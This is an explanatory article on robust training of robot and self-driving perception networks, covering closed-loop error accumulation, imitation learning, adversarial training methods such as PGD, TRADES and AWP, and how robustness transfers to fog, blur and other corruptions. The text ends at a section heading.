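# Robust training of robot perception and its effect on closed-loop safety

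## How robots use learned perception and how its errors affect motion

A robot with learned perception uses a neural network to turn camera images, laser scans or other sensor readings into information for controlling its motion, such as the position of a pedestrian, the edge of a lane or a steering angle. Engineers train the network on recorded examples, and its outputs tend to get worse on inputs unlike those examples, such as a night street after training in daylight. Robust training refers to methods that try to prepare the network for such inputs. Some alter the training images with the most damaging small pixel changes a search can find. Others add simulated rain and fog, scenes with random colours and textures, or situations chosen because they make the robot steer badly.

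A perception network that gets more images right doesn't necessarily make a moving robot safer. *Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning* (Lechner, Hasani and colleagues, 2021) points out that training on worst-case pixel changes has been studied mainly in image classification, where accuracy is a natural measure. A robot acts continuously, and the stability of its control loop, for example, may matter more than accuracy. A car can leave its lane with one perception network and barely wobble with another that has the same average error.

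### Two designs

*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the classical design for self-driving cars, which is a chain of modules. A perception module detects and classifies objects, marks the drivable area and estimates the positions and speeds of other road users. A prediction module forecasts their paths over the next several seconds, a planner chooses a trajectory for the car, and a controller turns that trajectory into steering, throttle and brake commands. Any of these modules may use neural networks, and the perception module nearly always does.

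In this design a perception error has a physical meaning, such as a car placed 2 m too far away or a missed pedestrian. Engineers can measure the error, smooth it over time and have the planner leave a margin for it. How much it matters depends on the components that use the perception output. On the mobile robot that Lechner and colleagues built, one network classifies an operator's gestures and a simple state machine uses the result to switch the robot on or off. If the network wrongly outputs "enable" while the robot is already enabled, the robot's behavior does not change, but the error lowers accuracy as much as any other. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in driving, where perception modules may optimize detection scores that are only weakly related to planning.

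The alternative is a single network that maps images to actions. Pomerleau described an early one in *ALVINN* in 1988, which took camera and laser rangefinder images and output a direction of travel. The simpler version in his *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* mapped a 30 by 32 pixel image to 30 possible steering directions through only five hidden units, and drove a converted Chevy van at up to 20 miles per hour. Tesla moved its Full Self-Driving software to this design in 2024, according to Nebot and Berrio Perez. Many robot arms now use vision-language-action models (VLAs), large networks of this kind that turn camera images and a written instruction into arm movements.

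A single network may produce no intermediate perception estimate, so its errors may be visible only in the robot's actions, and engineers may have no estimate to which they can add a safety margin. However, Guan and colleagues note that many systems labelled "end-to-end" keep internal maps, object lists or safety filters, and differ from the classical chain mainly in that all their parts are trained together for the final driving behaviour. They also warn that joint training allows shortcuts, in which the network relies on the car's own speed or route and underuses the images.

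### Standard training, distribution shift and the closed loop

Standard training (also empirical risk minimization) looks for the network weights θ that minimize the average loss over the training data as collected:

(1/N) Σᵢ L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ))

Here f is the network with weights θ, xᵢ is one of N training inputs, yᵢ is the correct output for xᵢ, and the loss L measures how far the network's output is from yᵢ. This average does not limit any single error, and it constrains the network's outputs only on inputs like those in the training data.

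Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a network trained on and those it receives in use. For example, Pomerleau trained ALVINN on a poorly defined dirt road with a ditch along its right side. The network drove well in the direction it had trained on, but in the opposite direction it swerved from one side of the road to the other. Its hidden units detected the road only weakly and relied heavily on the ditch, which was now on the left. Nothing in the training data had favored the road's edges over the ditch as a steering cue.

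An open-loop test runs the network on recorded inputs and compares its outputs with the recorded correct ones. A wrong steering angle lowers the accuracy score but does not change the next image. In a closed-loop test, the robot's actions change what its camera records next, so errors can build up, but the robot can also correct them. Open-loop tests are inexpensive and repeatable, but as Guan and colleagues note, they cannot measure recovery from the network's own mistakes. Some tests combine the two methods. In *DriveE2E* (2025), the simulator renders new images from wherever the tested car has driven, while the other traffic follows recorded paths and does not react to the car.

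Many robot arm policies predict a short sequence of actions, called a "chunk", and carry out part of it before processing a new image. Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) report in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* that leading systems act for up to half a second or a second without processing a new image. The arm still operates in closed loop, since its actions determine the next image, but it cannot correct an error until it processes that image.

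### Kinds of input change

Worst-case pixel changes are the least visible kind of image change. An attacker or a search program looks for the change that does the most damage within a fixed limit on each pixel, called the attack budget ε and often given in steps of the 0 to 255 colour scale. Lechner and colleagues changed their gesture network's output from a stop command to an activation command by altering each colour channel by at most two steps, which people cannot see. Random noise of the same size would rarely do this, because the damage comes from choosing which way to shift each pixel. These changes therefore represent an attack more than anything weather or a camera would produce.

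Sensor corruptions arise in the measuring equipment and degrade the record of an unchanged scene. They include noise in low light, motion blur, compression artefacts, dirt or water on the lens, and missing laser returns. Natural changes, such as nightfall, changing seasons and weather, alter the appearance of the scene itself. They can change nearly every pixel by a large amount without changing the correct steering angle.

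Mallak and Maalouf, in *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number*, measured the effects of several of these changes. They trained driving networks under one set of conditions, then varied one factor at a time in closed-loop tests in VISTA, a simulator that re-renders real recordings. Success meant completing 200 simulation steps, just under seven seconds of driving, so the results describe early failures. Switching from day to night reduced success by about 31% on average, and light rain reduced it by about 7%. Changes of season reduced it by between about 10% (summer to autumn) and about 85% (autumn to spring). The effects were not additive. Night combined with an urban scene reduced success slightly less than either change alone, whereas some combinations of season and night reduced it by over 80%.

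New scenes change the content of the input, for example to a different town, unfamiliar road layouts or objects absent from the training data. In the tests by Mallak and Maalouf, switching from rural to urban roads reduced performance by about 31%, roughly the same as nightfall, while replacing cars with animals reduced it by about 10%.

A camera's viewpoint can change because a technician mounts it a few centimetres higher or a knock tilts it. It also changes whenever the robot's own errors take it off its usual path, which can happen on a clear day on a familiar road. For example, a car half a metre from the lane centre records images that a carefully centred driver hardly ever produces.

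### Safety and task success

A robot can succeed at its task, such as reaching a goal, finishing a route or putting a cup on a shelf, and still be unsafe because it collides with something, leaves the road or presses too hard along the way. *SafeStage* (2026) uses the term "unsafe success" for a run that meets the task specification but is physically unsafe. Success and safety often go together, but a success rate does not reflect unsafe events unless the test's definition of success rules them out.

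*Successful but Unsafe* (Pham, Luong and Le, 2026) tested six published agents that follow written directions through simulated homes. A run counted as successful if the agent stopped within 3 m of the goal. Between 38.5% and 56.8% of the successful runs included contact with an obstacle, meaning that the simulator cut short a forward step that would have left the walkable floor. The study did not measure the force of contact. The usual simulator setting lets an agent slide along a wall it has hit. When contact blocked the step instead, success fell by 11.7 to 36.1 percentage points, so part of the original success had depended on sliding.

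A robot arm must touch things to do its work, so counting contacts is the wrong way to measure its safety. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) instead sets limits, including 200 newtons of contact force, 15 degrees of tilt for an object that could spill, and 5 mm of movement for an object the arm should have left alone. Fifteen VLAs succeeded in more than 90% of simulated tabletop runs, but 18% to 28% of their runs broke at least one limit. These shares depend on where the limits are set. Counting violations also does not distinguish a force of 201 newtons from one of 500, so Fan and colleagues score severity as well.

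Task success is still related to safety. *SafeManip* (2026) found that, in every policy tested, failed runs broke safety rules about 1.7 to 7 times as often as successful ones for each situation in which a rule applied. A training method that raises success may therefore also prevent some unsafe events, but researchers can only tell whether others remain by counting them.

### A lane-keeping example

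A small calculation shows why average error says so little about motion. Let e(t) be a car's lateral offset from the lane centre at step t, in metres, positive to the left. The perception network outputs the estimate e(t) + n(t), where n(t) is the perception error, and at each step the controller removes a fifth of the estimated offset:

e(t+1) = e(t) − 0.2 [e(t) + n(t)] = 0.8e(t) − 0.2n(t)

With perfect perception any offset shrinks by a fifth per step. With errors, a car that starts in the centre ends up at

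e(t) = −0.2 [n(t−1) + 0.8n(t−2) + 0.8²n(t−3) + …]

which is a weighted average of past errors with the sign reversed, and recent errors weigh most. Errors of opposite sign cancel. Errors of the same sign pile up until the offset is as large as the error itself.

The table compares four error patterns over 100 steps. All have a mean absolute size of 0.3 m.

| Perception error | Mean absolute error | Mean squared error | Effect on the car |
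|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 m at every step, same sign | 0.3 m | 0.09 m² | settles 0.3 m off centre |
| 0.3 m at every step, alternating sign | 0.3 m | 0.09 m² | settles into a swing of about 0.03 m to each side |
| 3 m at every tenth step, same sign | 0.3 m | 0.9 m² | peaks at about 0.67 m off centre |
| 3 m at 10 consecutive steps, same sign | 0.3 m | 0.9 m² | peaks at about 2.7 m off centre |

Under the constant error, the car's offset settles where e = 0.8e − 0.06, which gives e = −0.3. Under the alternating error, the offset flips sign at every step, so its size a satisfies 1.8a = 0.06, which gives a ≈ 0.033. Ten consecutive errors of 3 m push the car 3 × (1 − 0.8¹⁰) ≈ 2.68 m to the side. If the same ten errors come ten steps apart, each one pushes the car 0.6 m, and almost 90% of that offset fades before the next error.

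In a lane 3.5 m wide, a car 1.8 m wide has 0.85 m to spare on each side. Three of the four error patterns keep the car in its lane, but the last puts it entirely in the next lane. Mean squared error gives more weight to large errors, but it is no better at distinguishing the patterns where the difference matters. It is the same for the constant and alternating errors, and the same for the scattered and bunched errors.

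Lechner and colleagues define three types of error that capture part of this. The types differ in the inputs on which the errors occur, not in when they occur. Let η be the largest acceptable loss and 𝔻 the set of all inputs x the robot can encounter, each with its correct output y.

An error is systematic if it exceeds the tolerance η on every input, so that L(y, f(x)) > η for all (x, y) in 𝔻. For example, a steady bias of 0.3 m is a systematic error in a system that tolerates 0.2 m.

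A transient error affects a single input but not its close neighbours. Formally, L(y′, f(x′)) > η at the point (x′, y′), but L(y, f(x)) < η for every (x, y) with 0 < ‖x − x′‖ ≤ r, where r is a small distance. The isolated 3 m errors are transient if a slightly different image would have given a good estimate.

A conditional error affects a region D of the inputs. The expected loss is above a threshold η inside D and below it outside. For example, if the network fails whenever the sun is low and straight ahead, the car's inputs will stay in D for many steps in a row, so the errors will be bunched together in time.

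Transient and systematic errors are the extreme cases of conditional errors, where D is a single point and the whole of 𝔻 respectively. Lechner and colleagues prove that training with safety constraints tends to cause conditional errors. The type of error alone does not determine how the car moves. Predicting that also requires the errors' size, sign and timing, and the controller's response. The loss does not depend on an error's sign, so at a threshold of 0.2 m the alternating and constant patterns in the table are equally systematic, but the alternating one moves the car only a ninth as far. Transient errors could in principle also occur in several consecutive frames.

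### How errors accumulate in imitation-learned policies

In closed loop, the perception error also depends on where the car is, because the camera image does. The lane example leaves this out by treating the error as external. Suppose the network is accurate near the lane centre but has no training images from beyond 1 m, where it places the car on the wrong side of the centre at half the true distance. The controller then steers away from the centre, and the offset grows by 10% per step. The car still recovers from a disturbance of 0.67 m, but it never recovers from one of 2.7 m, even though perception near the centre is back to normal.

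Imitation learning is prone to this problem. A policy (the rule, here a network, that maps inputs to actions) learns from an expert's recorded demonstrations, usually through standard training on pairs of inputs and expert actions, called behaviour cloning. Good demonstrations contain few mistakes and therefore few examples of recovery. Pomerleau saw this with the driving network ALVINN, because a person who drives down the middle of the road never shows the network how to get back there. To address this, he shifted and rotated each camera image in software, by up to 1.25 m and 6 degrees, to produce 14 extra images in which the van appeared out of place, and corrected the steering direction for each.

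*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) proves that if a policy disagrees with the expert with probability p per step on the states the expert visits, it makes at most pT² mistakes on average over a run of T steps. The first mistake may take the robot somewhere unfamiliar, where the policy may keep making mistakes for the rest of the run. Summing over the steps at which the first mistake could happen gives roughly pT²/2 mistakes. With p = 0.001 and T = 100, a policy that always recovers makes 0.1 mistakes per run on average, and one that never recovers makes about 5. An open-loop test on the expert's recordings would give both policies the same score.

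Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, showed the effect in a kart-racing game on a track with open edges. Training on more laps of expert driving did not reduce the number of falls, because the laps were nearly all alike. Their method, DAgger, lets the learned policy drive, asks the expert what it should have done in the states it reached, adds those answers to the data and trains again. After 15 rounds of about 1,000 examples each, the kart no longer fell off. The matching bound is upT, where T is the length of the run, p is now measured on the states the policy itself visits, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards. On a wide road u is small, but beside a drop it can be as large as T, and then DAgger's guarantee is no better than that of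 plain imitation.

Errors can also feed back through inputs other than the camera. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) describes a driving policy that receives its own previous action as an input. Human drivers who are braking usually keep braking, so repeating the last action is nearly always right on recorded data. In closed loop, if the policy brakes once by mistake, it keeps braking because its previous action was to brake, and the car stays stopped.

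Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that, for continuous actions such as steering angles, accumulated error can grow exponentially with the length of the run. This can happen in systems where disturbances die out quickly by themselves, if the learned policy is smooth and deterministic and the learner has only the demonstrations. The result is a worst case, built from pairs of systems that the learner cannot distinguish using the demonstrations. The paper also proves that plain behaviour cloning avoids the problem if the demonstrations spread widely enough around the expert's usual path, which is roughly what Pomerleau's shifted images were for.

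The severity of compounding errors varies a good deal in practice. Spencer and colleagues found that plain behaviour cloning solved the common simulated benchmarks of the time, and argued that those benchmarks were too easy to show the problem. Robot arms do better when they carry out long chunks of actions, and the usual explanation is that fewer decisions leave fewer chances for errors to compound. Zeng and colleagues tested this explanation. On a simulated furniture-assembly task with at least 200 demonstrations, they found that the best chunk length depended much less on measures against compounding errors than on whether the demonstrator acted from memory of earlier steps. Compounding errors still mattered there, but less than their prominence in the literature suggests. A slow arm working over a table can often try again after an error, while a car at the edge of its lane may not have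 time to.

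## Adversarial training against small pixel changes

Adversarial training prepares a network for worst-case pixel changes by producing them during training. At each step, an algorithm searches for the small change to each training image that raises the network's loss the most. The network then learns from the altered image and the original correct output. The procedure is the same whether the network outputs an image class, a steering angle or an arm movement.

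### The min-max objective and one training step

Standard training minimizes the average loss on the images as collected. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, replaced the loss on each image with the highest loss an attacker could cause within the attack budget ε:

min over θ of (1/N) Σᵢ max over ‖δᵢ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ + δᵢ))

δᵢ is the change to image xᵢ, and ‖δᵢ‖∞ ≤ ε means no pixel value changes by more than ε. The inner maximization is the attack, and the outer minimization is the training. If training brought this objective close to zero, no change within this limit could cause a large error on a training image.

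Neither problem has an exact solution that a computer can find in reasonable time. Even deciding whether a damaging change exists for one image is NP-hard, as Lechner, Amini and colleagues (2022) note in *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning*. Training therefore alternates between an approximate attack and an ordinary weight update. On CIFAR-10, a standard test set of 32 by 32 pixel images in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues used a budget of 8 colour steps, and one training step went as follows:

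1. Take a batch of images and add a random change within the budget to every pixel value.
2. Run the network on the altered images and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to each pixel value, keeping the weights fixed.
3. Move every pixel value by 2 colour steps in the direction that raises the loss. Where this takes a value more than 8 steps from the original, set it back to the limit.
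4. Repeat the second and third operations until the images have moved seven times.
5. Compute the loss on the altered images with the original labels, and change the weights in the direction that lowers it.

The weight update treats the altered images as fixed, although changing the weights also changes which alteration is worst. Danskin's theorem justifies this for a smooth loss and an exact maximizer, because the gradient at the worst input then gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. In practice, neither condition holds exactly, but Mądry and colleagues found that the worst-case loss fell steadily during training anyway.

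The attack takes up most of the computation, because seven moves need seven extra forward and backward passes through the network for each weight update. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) puts the usual slowdown at more than tenfold, although faster variants exist.

### Searching for the most damaging change

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is the simplest attack. It computes the gradient once and moves every pixel value by the full budget:

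x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(y, f(x)))

This would be the best possible attack if the loss were a linear function of the pixels, because each pixel would then raise the loss most by moving as far as it can in its own harmful direction. A colour image of 160 by 48 pixels has 23,040 values. If all of them matter equally, shifting each one in its harmful direction raises a linear loss by 23,040 times the effect of shifting one. Random shifts of the same size mostly cancel, and typically change the loss by only about √23,040 ≈ 152 times that effect. An attack can therefore succeed with changes far smaller than ordinary camera noise.

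Real losses curve, so the direction that was harmful at the original image may stop being harmful partway. The iterated method (I-FGSM) takes k smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one, starting from δ₀ = 0:

δⱼ = δⱼ₋₁ + (ε/k) · sign(∇ₓ L(y, f(x + δⱼ₋₁)))

After k steps no pixel value can have moved by more than ε. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the attack in the training step above, allows a step size α that is larger than ε/k and starts from a random point within the budget:

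xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(y, f(xₜ))))

The projection Π moves any pixel value outside the permitted range to the nearest permitted value. Larger steps let the search reach the limit of that range and then continue along it.

The attack used in training affects which attacks a network can resist. Mądry and colleagues found that when large pixel changes were allowed, networks trained on FGSM images learned to handle only the narrow set of changes that FGSM produces and had no robustness against PGD. Networks trained on PGD images also resisted the other attacks they tried. To check whether PGD was missing much worse changes, they restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final losses were nearly the same every time. Gradient-based search is therefore unlikely to find a much worse change easily, although one could still exist.

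Robust accuracy measured with an attack is therefore an upper limit on the true robust accuracy. For one wide network trained with PGD, *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020) reports robust accuracy of 56.1% against 20-step PGD and 52.6% against AutoAttack, which combines several stronger attacks. A guaranteed lower limit requires a proof that covers every change within the budget, such as one based on bounds on the network's output.

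### TRADES and adversarial weight perturbation

TRADES, the method of Zhang and colleagues, starts by splitting the robust error into two parts. An altered image can be misclassified because the network was already wrong about the original, or because the original was right but close enough to a decision boundary for the attack to push it across. The training objective has one term for each part:

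min over θ of (1/N) Σᵢ { L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ)) + β · max over ‖xᵢ′ − xᵢ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(f(xᵢ), f(xᵢ′)) }

The first term is the standard loss on the unaltered image. The second penalizes any difference between the outputs on the original and altered images, whether or not the original output was correct. The weight β (1/λ in the paper's notation) sets how much the second term counts. PGD searches for the altered image, starting from a tiny random change because at the original image the two outputs are identical and the gradient is zero. The second term does not use the label, so training can also apply it to unlabelled images.

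Engineers can directly control the balance between clean and robust accuracy by changing the weight β. When Zhang and colleagues raised β from 0.1 to 5 on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy rose from 26.5% to 50.6% and clean accuracy fell from 91.3% to 81.7%. On MNIST, a much easier set of handwritten digits, clean accuracy fell by only a quarter of a percentage point over the same range. The loss of clean accuracy therefore depends heavily on the task.

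Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) addresses a different problem, which is that adversarial training overfits badly. In one run in *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, a network reached 84% robust accuracy on its CIFAR-10 training images but only 43% on test images. AWP adds a second attack, this time on the weights:

min over θ of max over v of (1/N) Σᵢ max over ‖δᵢ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ + δᵢ; θ + v)), with ‖vₗ‖ ≤ γ‖θₗ‖ in every layer l

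The limit on v is relative to the size of each layer's weights, typically a fraction of a percent. An absolute limit would mean little, because in many networks one can multiply one layer's weights by ten and divide the next layer's by ten without changing the output. In each step, the algorithm first finds the altered images, then shifts the weights a little in the direction that raises the loss over the whole batch. It computes the weight gradient at the shifted point and applies the update to the original weights:

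θ ← θ − κ · ∇L evaluated at θ + v

where κ is the learning rate. This favours weights whose neighbours also have a low worst-case loss. It adds about 8% to training time.

With AWP, the robust accuracy of a small network at the end of training rose from 44.4% to 54.7%. Stopping earlier achieves most of that gain without AWP, since the best checkpoint reached 52.8% without it and 55.4% with it. Clean accuracy hardly changed. For a wide network, it went from 86.1% to 85.6% with ordinary adversarial training and from 84.7% to 85.4% with TRADES. AWP therefore improves robustness at roughly the same clean accuracy, but it does not recover the clean accuracy lost through adversarial training.

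### Why robustness can cost clean accuracy

In some problems, accuracy and robustness conflict no matter which network is used. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which the input is a single number between 0 and 1, and the correct label alternates between intervals of width ε. A classifier that gets every input right has a robust error of 100%, because every input lies within ε of an interval with the other label. A classifier that always gives the same answer is wrong half the time, but no attack can change its answer, so its robust error is also 50%, the lowest possible.

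For ordinary photographs and the usual limits on pixel changes, people give the original and altered images the same label, so accurate and robust recognition should be possible in principle. The difficulty seems to lie in what networks learn from limited data. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (Wang, Ding and Wang, 2026) traces a common explanation to work by Ilyas and colleagues: images contain faint patterns that predict the label well but that a small change can erase or reverse. Standard training uses these patterns because they lower the average loss. Adversarial training discourages their use, and accuracy drops if the network finds nothing equally informative to replace them.

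Network capacity also matters, because a boundary that keeps a distance of ε from every training image is more complicated than one that only separates the images. Mądry and colleagues found that small networks trained against PGD assigned every image to the same class, although the same networks learned to classify well under standard training.

### A steering example

The effect of discarding a faint feature is easy to calculate for steering. Suppose a car needs to move sideways by s metres to return to the lane centre. The sign of s gives the direction, and its magnitude is uniform on [0, 1]. The only cue in the image is a faint feature of strength ηs, which changes by η colour steps per metre. The network outputs the correction gs, where g is its learned gain. Standard training learns a gain of 1, which gives exactly the right correction.

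An attack within the budget can shift the feature by ε, which shifts the output by gr, where r = ε/η. In the worst case this adds to the error the network already makes, so the error has size (1 − g)|s| + rg. Squaring this and averaging over s gives the adversarial loss for gains between 0 and 1:

(1 − g)²/3 + rg(1 − g) + r²g²

Setting the derivative to zero gives g = (2 − 3r)/(2 − 6r + 6r²). For r up to 1/2, this is at least 1, so the best gain is 1. Above r = 1/2, the best gain falls quickly, and it is 0 from r = 2/3 onward.

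The lane-keeping controller from the earlier example removes a fifth of the estimated offset at each step. If wind or a sloping road also pushes the car sideways by a constant 0.05 m per step, the car's offset e settles where 0.2ge = 0.05, with g as the gain, so e = 0.25/g. The table uses a budget of 8 colour steps and assumes that the network's response stays linear.

| Feature strength η (colour steps per metre) | r = ε/η | Best gain under attack | Clean mean squared error | Steady offset under the push |
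|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 or more | 0.5 or less | 1 | 0 | 0.25 m |
| 14.5 | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.03 m² | 0.37 m |
| 13.3 | 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.14 m² | 0.70 m |
| 12.3 | 0.65 | 0.08 | 0.28 m² | 3.2 m |
| 12 or less | 0.67 or more | 0 | 0.33 m² | grows without limit |

At r = 0.6, adversarial training makes the steady offset 2.8 times larger. The car still has 0.15 m to spare in the 3.5 m lane, but it would leave the lane if the feature were slightly fainter. The network always corrects too little, so its errors never cancel while the disturbance lasts.

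The improvement in robustness is small by comparison. At r = 0.6, the adversarial loss falls about 11%, from 0.36 m² at full gain to 0.32 m² at the best gain. Even this improvement does not last in closed loop. If an attacker holds the feature 0.6 m off, the car settles where the network's output is zero, which is 0.6 m from the centre at any positive gain. A lower gain only makes the car move there more slowly, so an attack lasting five steps moves it 0.40 m at full gain and 0.19 m at a gain of 0.36. But if a long attack acts in the same direction as the sideways push, the offsets add up to 0.85 m at full gain and 1.3 m at the lower gain, so the adversarially trained network does worse even under the attack it was trained against.

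TRADES with squared errors has the same effect, but more gradually. Its loss is (1 − g)²/3 + βr²g², and the gain that minimizes it is g = 1/(1 + 3βr²). At r = 0.6, this is 0.48 for β = 1 and 0.13 for β = 6. The gain is below 1 for any nonzero r, not just above a threshold, so a high β also weakens the response to fairly strong features.

The example is deliberately unfavourable to adversarial training because the network has only one cue. If the road also had a bold edge line, the network could rely on the line instead of the faint feature and keep a gain of 1. Adversarial training should therefore reduce control performance most where the useful cues are faint, such as on worn or unmarked roads.

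### The argument for larger networks

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that a network needs far more parameters to fit its training data smoothly than to fit it at all. Their measure of smoothness is the Lipschitz constant Lip(f), the most that the output can change per unit of change in the input. For n training examples with d input values each and a network with p parameters, they show that

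Lip(f) ≥ roughly (τ/σ) · √(nd/p)

up to logarithmic factors. Here σ² is the noise in the labels, meaning the part that no function of the input can predict, and τ is the amount by which the network's mean squared training error lies below σ². With p ≈ n parameters, a network can fit the data, but its Lipschitz constant must be of order √d, which is large for images. Keeping the constant small takes about nd parameters.

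The proof uses isoperimetry, a property of many high-dimensional distributions that makes a smooth function take nearly the same value on almost all inputs. A fixed function with Lipschitz constant L therefore matches n random labels with probability of only about exp(−nd/L²). A network with p parameters can represent roughly exp(p) distinguishable functions. For one of them to have a reasonable chance of fitting the labels, p must be at least about nd/L², and rearranging this gives the bound.

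Bubeck and Sellke also tried to apply the law to real data, in a discussion they call highly speculative. Because the pixels of a photograph are far from independent, they replaced the pixel count with a guess at the effective dimension, about a hundredth as large. For ImageNet, a collection of about 14 million labelled photographs, they estimated that a robust network would need 10 to 100 billion parameters. Robustly trained networks of the time had 100 million to 1 billion, which might explain why none was very robust.

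The estimate is very sensitive to that guess. The gesture dataset that Lechner, Amini and colleagues used for a mobile robot has 2,029 colour images of 256 by 256 pixels. If every pixel value counts as a dimension, nd is about 400 million, more than the 304 million parameters of the largest network they trained on it. If d is a hundred times smaller, nd is about 4 million, and even their smallest network had several times that many parameters. We therefore cannot tell from the law whether those networks were large enough.

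The bound also gives only a necessary size, so a huge network can still be fragile. It concerns Euclidean distance, whereas the usual attack budget limits the change to each pixel separately. It applies only to networks that fit the training data more closely than the noise allows, so stopping training early may avoid it. Researchers do not yet know how smoothness on the training data relates to robust accuracy on new data.

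Later work has changed the conditions on the bound. Wu, Huang and Zhang (2022), in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, found that for arbitrary data on a bounded space the bound loses the factor d and weakens to order √(n/p). They also showed that if the number of examples grows fast enough relative to the dimension, no function of any size can fit noisy data with a bounded Lipschitz constant. *Does Order Matter* (2026) describes an extension from squared error to common classification losses. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (2026) recovers the original bound for a wider class of distributions, under an extra condition on the network's capacity.

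### The trade-off in recent networks

Wang and colleagues still found the trade-off in tests published in October 2026 of vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. They fine-tuned pretrained networks with PGD at a budget of 8. On CIFAR-10, the clean accuracy of a network with 85 million parameters fell from 96.3% to 85.0%, while its accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 0% to 41.2%. A network of the same type with a quarter of the parameters did almost as well, losing 11.4 percentage points of clean accuracy and reaching 40.5% under attack.

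Wang and colleagues also tested whether the accuracy loss comes from changing too many weights. They trained only the 5% of weights with the largest gradients under attack. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose slightly to 41.6%, but clean accuracy fell further, to 82.6%. With TRADES, the same approach raised clean accuracy from 86.2% to 87.0% and left robust accuracy about the same. Training all the weights with a third objective, MART, which emphasizes examples the network gets wrong, gave 44.7% robust accuracy but only 75.9% clean accuracy. Clean accuracy stayed well below the original 96.3% in every case.

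These results are weak evidence about networks with billions of parameters, since the largest in the study had 86 million. The training recipe evidently matters as well as size. The wide network from 2020 described above had 86.1% clean accuracy and 52.6% robust accuracy, both higher than the newer transformer's at nearly the same budget. On robot tasks, Lechner, Amini and colleagues found that larger networks and AWP helped, but that the accuracy lost still outweighed the robustness gained.

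### Transfer to noise, blur, fog and natural shifts

A robot is much more likely to encounter fog than an attacker, so it matters whether robustness to pixel attacks carries over to other image changes. *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (Rusak, Schott and colleagues, 2020) has the most detailed comparison, though it is now dated. It tested networks on ImageNet-C, which applies 15 kinds of corruption at five levels of severity to ImageNet photographs. The table gives accuracy for a 152-layer network with standard training and for an adversarially trained version that also had a denoising layer added.

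| Corruption | Standard training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 35.7% | 35.2% |
| Defocus blur | 45.1% | 22.1% |
| Motion blur | 48.4% | 30.9% |
| Snow | 38.7% | 42.0% |
| Fog | 49.1% | 4.6% |
| Low contrast | 42.8% | 9.3% |
| Pixelation | 50.5% | 54.1% |
| Average of all 15 | 45.0% | 35.0% |

Fog and low contrast nearly disabled the adversarially trained network. A smaller, 50-layer network showed the same pattern, falling from 45.8% to 5.8% in fog. A plausible reason is that both corruptions shrink the differences between neighbouring pixels, so a network that has learned to ignore small differences may have almost nothing left to use, like the steering network when its feature becomes too faint. Rusak and colleagues did not test this explanation.

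Other studies from that period disagreed. Rusak and colleagues cite one that found gains from a form of adversarial training on smaller images, one that found mixed results, and one that found better robustness to JPEG compression and elastic distortion on 100 ImageNet classes. In their own tests on all the ImageNet classes, the adversarially trained 50-layer network also did better on JPEG compression than the standard one (56.3% against 53.4%), but the 152-layer one did slightly worse than its standard counterpart. Adversarial training may help with corruptions that add fine, local disturbances, but even there the benefit is inconsistent.

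The newest results are, on average, in the same direction. Wang and colleagues tested their 85-million-parameter transformer on corrupted versions of three datasets, including CIFAR-100 (100 classes) and TinyImageNet (200 classes), again averaging over 15 corruptions and five severities.

| Dataset | Clean accuracy, before and after adversarial training | Accuracy on corrupted images, before and after |
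|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 96.3% → 85.0% | 86.8% → 76.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 86.1% → 64.1% | 68.5% → 52.9% |
| TinyImageNet | 80.9% → 58.8% | 51.8% → 28.0% |

Adversarial training lowered accuracy on corrupted images in all three cases, by 11 to 24 percentage points. Most of this loss also appears on clean images. On CIFAR-100, the adversarially trained network lost a slightly smaller share of its clean accuracy to the corruptions than the original did, but its clean accuracy was so much lower that it still did worse on the corrupted images. The averages do not show whether fog and low contrast remain the worst cases.

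There is less evidence on natural shifts. On a newly collected test set for the CIFAR-10 classes, the adversarially trained transformer scored 72.8%, about 12 percentage points below its score on the original test set. Wang and colleagues give no figure for the network before adversarial training, so it is unclear whether the training helped or hurt.

Robustness to one corruption does not seem to carry over to others either. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026) uses "adversarial" for blur and noise rather than for pixel attacks. Its networks improved on the corruption they had trained on but not on other kinds. In these tests, their accuracy on clean images hardly changed, a much smaller loss than adversarial training causes.

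Adversarial training has a clear advantage when an attack and a corruption occur together. On the most severely corrupted CIFAR-10 images, Wang and colleagues' original network scored 77.0% without an attack and 0% with one, while the adversarially trained network scored 69.6% and 25.2%. A robot benefits from this only if someone can alter its camera images, but the lower accuracy affects every frame.

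## Tests of adversarially trained perception on robots and in driving simulators

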